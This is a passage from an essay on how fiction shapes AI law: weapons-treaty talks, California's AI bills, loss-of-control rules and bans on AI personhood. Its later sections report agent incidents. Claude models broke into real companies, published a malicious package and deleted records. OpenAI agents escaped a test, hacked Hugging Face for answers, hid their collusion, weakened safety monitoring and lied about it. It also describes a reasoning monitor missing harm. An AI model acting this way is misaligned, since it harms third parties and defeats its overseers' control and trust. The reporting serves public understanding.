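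Russia resisted most, blocking the agenda on the first day, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons and refusing to accept the word "negotiate". The Guardian reported that some diplomats thought the Russian delegation was filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The head of the delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind.

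The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had argued in March that existing law was enough, ThePrint reported, but diplomats credited its delegates with seeking a compromise in November. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

Bot Mutiny's summary lists China among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. China may give up little by this if it still defines the weapons as it did in 2018. Its support would mean more if it accepted the expert group's definition, which covers a munition that chooses among radar signals.

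### A ban written in Russia

*United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use* (Begishev, 2026) proposes the kind of treaty that the Russian government has resisted. Despite its title, it is the work of a Russian legal scholar, published in a law journal, and has no official standing. It is modelled on the treaty on chemical weapons and does not draw on fiction. Like that treaty, it would set up a conference of member states, a 41-member executive body and a technical secretariat that sends out inspectors.

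The draft bans any weapon that selects and hits targets without "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Begishev sets four conditions for such control. People must understand the weapon and its surroundings, be able to make informed decisions and intervene in time, bear responsibility for lethal force, and be able to monitor the weapon throughout its use. The radar-hunting munition would be illegal if the crew lost contact with it after launch. It might be allowed if an operator supervised it continuously and could stop it, because an exception covers such weapons when they operate for a limited time in a limited area.

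Another exception covers non-military systems for law enforcement. As written, it would permit a police drone that chooses whom to shoot, which the Red Cross specifically fears. The timetable is also unrealistic. Members would have to destroy or modify their autonomous weapons within eight months of the treaty's entry into force, whereas the chemical weapons treaty allowed ten years and the United States took 26. No article specifies how many countries must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, so it is unclear when the eight months would begin.

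### Rules and recommended targets

Fourteen years after *Losing Humanity*, no binding international rule deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Fiction has left one visible trace in the diplomatic texts. Under one of the guiding principles that the expert group adopted in 2018 and 2019, policy on these weapons should not "anthropomorphize" the technology. This is the clearest use of the humanoid robot as a counterexample in the talks, although the principle names no film. The principle also has a practical purpose, since under the group's later draft the laws of war bind states and individuals, "not machines". The more detailed clauses on duration, area and deactivation came from military practice and humanitarian law.

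The phrase "killer robots" helped to set the agenda, and news agencies still used it in headlines in November 2026. But it was not the only reason for the talks. The campaign also had experienced organisers, and in 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on the weapons. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign had followed the model of earlier weapons bans too closely. A treaty can list landmines because they are objects, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often by updating its software.

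The focus on machines that fire by themselves leaves out software that recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts. In both accounts a human approved each strike, so Lavender falls outside the Pentagon's and the UN's definitions of autonomous weapons.

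The pace leaves little time for that approval. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian refers to investigative reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If fifty officers shared the work equally, each would have three minutes per target. The judge who signs a finished draft has a similar problem, but the losing party can usually appeal.

The campaign's language probably contributed to this gap, since it encourages people to ask whether a robot pulled the trigger, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The states that use targeting software had their own reasons to keep it out of a treaty, and campaigners have not ignored it. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield. The General Assembly also adopted a separate,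 non-binding resolution on military AI in December 2024. In the weapons talks, the clause closest to the problem required people to review targets chosen by AI, but the American and Russian lawyers had removed it in September.

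## Is loss of control science fiction? Laws and incidents, 2022 to 2026

The diplomats in Geneva worried mostly about weapons that carry out bad orders. Legislators in the United States, Europe and China have meanwhile taken up loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This is the plot of *R.U.R.* and of many robot films since. Opponents of new rules have noticed the likeness and are quick to call the danger science fiction.

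### The argument that films distort policy

An article in a Santa Clara University law journal turns this answer into a full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For decades, films and television series have shown computers, robots and androids that disobey, malfunction or rebel, and then kill people.
2. Social science research indicates that such stories encourage audiences to see AI in a negative light.
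3. People now call AI an existential threat and propose a pause in its development, a moratorium or a federal agency that licenses advanced models.
4. A pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. Licences may stifle innovation and make companies less competitive.
5. Policy makers should therefore account for the distorting influence of fiction before they decide.

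Films have shown many murderous machines, but they also gave audiences Data and the second Terminator, who protects the hero. It is harder to establish whether these stories change what people believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, and a film supplies a vivid example. George Gerbner, a communication scholar, found that heavy television viewers thought the world more dangerous than light viewers did. His critics objected that heavy viewers may live in more dangerous neighbourhoods. Young and Carpenter's survey on killer robots has the same weakness.

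Studies of attitudes to robots and AI in general do not all support the thesis. In 2016 S. Shyam Sundar and two colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans about the robots they remembered from films. Those who remembered more film robots were less anxious about robots. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented a representative British sample with eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern, and a quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. These results may reflect the influence of fiction, but the survey could not show whether the concern came from fiction or from something else, such as fear of losing a job to a machine.

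The argument is weakest where it claims that frightened audiences led to proposals for pauses and licences, because many of the proposals came from people who build AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues later that year, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. These researchers have seen the films too, and their estimates are guesses, but they also know what the systems can do.

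A preference for existing arrangements would make a moratorium hard to lift, but it also makes rules hard to introduce where none exist. Some past restrictions were easier to lift than others. Biologists who stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 agreed within a year on how to resume most of them, whereas the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land dates from 1973 and President Trump did not order its repeal until 2025.

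Whether films have made people too afraid is a separate question from whether the danger is real. If screenwriters choose rebellious machines because they make exciting plots, and would have chosen them whether or not real machines were ever going to be dangerous, then the films are equally likely in either case. By Bayes' rule, they therefore don't change the odds that the danger is real. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and about atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs were later built.

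Legislators who want to correct for the influence of fiction should therefore ask what a fear is based on. A fear based only on films deserves no weight, and a test result deserves the same weight whether or not it resembles a film's plot. Legislators should also ask what the belief that a country must win an AI race is based on. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that beliefs influence AI regulation especially strongly because the technology is new and even experts understand it poorly. This applies to the belief in a race as much as to the belief that machines will revolt.

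A related complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. Headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried people more in any case.

### California's two bills

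The charge that loss of control is science fiction had its first big legislative test in California. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to prevent that harm, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. KQED reported that prominent figures in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns, were dismissing the risks the bill addressed as science fiction. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured SB 1047, called the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz the bill's most confrontational public opponent.

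Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that California's Senate Bill 1047 addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that opponents kept accusing his supporters of believing in "Terminator" threats, and that "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He wrote instead about new pathogens and cyberattacks on the power grid. He cited an expert who had tested a model intensively for its help with biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He also noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of this kind as a potential threat from their models.

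The bill was broader than Wiener's reply suggested. Its critical harms included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. By distancing himself from the Terminator, Wiener played down this clause on loss of control, which the events of 2026 made more relevant.

Wiener's opponents had better arguments than the comparison with films. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren objected that the bill tied liability to guidance that did not yet exist, and that no standard test could show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Wiener answered that the federal standards institute had issued a detailed draft, and that a law that waited for perfect standards would never pass. This was an ordinary disagreement about timing,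 and neither argument relied on science fiction.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a letter from trade groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it proved little. If no event occurs in *T* years, and events happen independently at a steady rate, statisticians can rule out with 95 percent confidence only rates above about 3/*T* a year. GPT-4, the model in wide use when the letter appeared, had been available for about 17 months, so its clean record rules out only rates above about two disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that models do not become more capable.

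Supporters answered the charge of science fiction by arguing that a company that really thinks the harms are impossible should not mind being liable for them. This is only partly fair, because although liability for a disaster that never happens costs little, the company would still have to pay for tests and audits.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and did not call the bill's concerns science fiction. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether the models were used in risky settings. The experts he then asked for advice noted in their June 2025 report that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

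Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the first bill's shutdown requirement and duty of care.

### The same risk in other texts

Loss of control has since become a regular item in official texts, some of them binding.

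| Text | Force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (2025) | Law since January 2026 | Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Law, applying from January 2027 | After amendments, close to California's approach, with 72 hours to report an incident. |
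| Code of practice for general-purpose AI models, EU (2025) | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | One of four risks that signatories must always assess. The definition mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking. |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, China (2025) | Guidance | Preventing loss of control is a guiding principle. |

Of these texts, the first version of the Chinese framework, from September 2024, reads most like a film plot. It warned that AI might become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. No American statute goes that far. AI researchers had discussed power-seeking for years, though, so the wording may not have come from a film.

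The EU also reversed itself. In 2017 the European Parliament cut the words about human control and survival from its resolution on robots. A recital of the 2024 AI Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the code of practice requires companies to test for these. The new wording describes a way a system can go wrong, whereas Parliament's draft referred only to machines cleverer than people, which gave engineers nothing to measure.

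### HAL and the marching robots

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which disliked the bill, developers would have to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and the department would collect data on dangers including loss-of-control scenarios. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the bill's attention to "scheming" by AI systems.

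After a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. In it he recalled HAL's rebellion in the film *2001*, then cited Hinton's view that AI would in time become smarter than humans. In a television interview reported in Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, Sanders argued that the "science fiction fear" was "not quite so outrageous" given what Hinton thought.

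When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, they had better evidence than HAL. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, relied on that summer's break-ins by AI agents and on the companies' past pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous. HAL was not essential to their case, since the bill would read the same without him.

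*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

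Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) found a serious drafting fault in the bill, which also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors had themselves announced that today's models can automate such research. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore outlaw models that companies already use, and people who merely possess or fund them could be breaking the law. The definition based on human performance has the same problem, because current models match people on a very broad range of tasks, and a court would have to decide how broad the range must be for the ban to apply. Casar has since talked about a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

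On 14 September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax and compared them to warnings about climate change. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes his summary of the supposed hoax: "Robots will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written two days earlier that a swarm of software agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but it concerned software, and Trump's posts answered a scenario from science fiction films instead.

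Trump also asked why an industry's leaders would call for regulation that might ruin them. Suspicion of their motives is reasonable, since rules can shut out smaller rivals, but it is not a reason to dismiss the break-ins, which several companies had reported about their own models.

### Four break-ins by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each, an evaluation partner set Claude a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it connected.

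Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to open an email account, so it tried to buy one by using other people's payment credentials or finding cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and registered with PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It then uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

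An unreleased research model checked at length whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so its restraint may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name matched the fictional target's. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

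In July Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. When separate copies of the model saw the same computer output without the preceding events, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models were biased towards evidence that let them continue and were reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

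The incidents resemble *WarGames* in reverse, since Mythos 5 treated real companies as parts of a game. Neither Mythos 5 nor the film's computer hates anybody. The incidents are less like *2001*, because HAL deceives the crew and kills to save itself, and the Claude models did neither.

The case of Mythos 5 also exposes a weakness in Asimov's reworded First Law and the Russian Model Convention, which both excuse harm that the robot does not know about. A model that interprets every sign of reality as part of a simulation could break into a database and still obey such a rule. Anthropic found the same problem in one of its own safeguards, a program that monitors models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was happening.

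These incidents were losses of control in the sense that the models clearly acted against their developer's intentions. It is doubtful whether the models were beyond human control, because people could have ended the runs, but nobody knew they needed to. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and Anthropic did not find the January 2026 incident until August. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the partner had sealed the test environment, so a victim's lawyer could argue carelessness without proving anything about what Claude believed.

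### OpenAI's agents

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was closer to the science fiction stories. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, to find the answers to an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and their coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

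OpenAI's agents acted secretly and together, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, who organise their revolt among themselves. But the agents were trying to pass a test, whereas Čapek's robots want to be masters, so a legislator who looked only for machines with an ambition to rule would have missed them.

Fiction may have contributed to the agents' language in a more direct way. Language models learn from text that includes a century of stories about rebellious machines, and some AI safety researchers suspect that models partly imitate those stories. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single one.

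Sceptics offered other explanations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was competing with OpenAI over who had broken into more companies, and notes that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Unlike film villains, the Claude models were responding to a request to attack something, but the requested target was fictional and the models chose the real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

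The newer Claude models behave better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. These models stated each time that they were in a simulation, this time correctly, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of its four cases, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. The conduct of OpenAI's agents comes closer to meeting the clause on deception, if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That clause is aimed at a model that deceives its makers, as HAL would. If a reckless model writes down what it is doing and its makers don't look, it can do the same damage without triggering the duty to report.

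### Laws that forbid robot persons

Some American states have instead taken the fictional idea of a robot person seriously enough to legislate against it. An Idaho law of 2022 denies legal personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's law of 2024 forbids government entities to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather or astronomical objects.

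These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking more about lakes than androids. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights, which a federal court struck down a year later, and campaigners in Utah wanted similar rights for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators seem to have added AI as one more thing that somebody might try to make a legal person.

The bans on legal personhood for robots change almost nothing for an injured person. In Idaho, the passer-by knocked down by the grocer's robot could not have sued the robot even before the ban, because no American state had made a robot a legal person. She can still sue the grocer and the manufacturer. A legislature that wanted to create electronic persons would first have to repeal its ban, but compulsory insurance would serve her just as well.

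The bans also do not stop software from acting through a company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, place it under a program's control by contract, and then withdraw, leaving the program with most of the practical powers of a legal person. Because the legal person is the company rather than the program, Idaho's wording does not cover this arrangement.

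Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, covers only AI and goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Owners or users would be responsible for the harm their AI systems cause, and developers and manufacturers would be responsible for defects. Claggett's stated reason for the marriage ban, which sounds like a response to a film, was that a program might acquire a spouse's powers over money or medical decisions. The ban on managing companies would close much of the gap that Bayern described.

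The responsibility clause matters more to the passer-by than the rest of the bill. If a court read it literally, the grocer would have to compensate her even if he had done everything properly, which comes close to strict liability. That would help her, but the loss would fall on a shopkeeper who cannot inspect the software, while the manufacturer would pay only if somebody proved a defect. The clause would also cover machines far less dangerous than delivery robots, which makes it as broad as Sukhanov's proposal to treat all AI as a source of increased danger.

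Declaring a machine nonsentient adds nothing to this, because the grocer's duty to pay doesn't depend on whether the robot has feelings. The declaration would matter only in a lawsuit like the one Solum imagined, in which an AI asks for its freedom. The statute would then settle a question that Solum wanted a court to decide on the evidence.

Two less noticed laws do more about responsibility without mentioning personhood. Utah's 2024 AI act bars a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules from arguing in its defense that a generative AI program made the offending statement. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's database, for example, the company cannot defend itself in a California lawsuit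 by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It may still dispute causation or show that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and arguments over foreseeability may take a long time.
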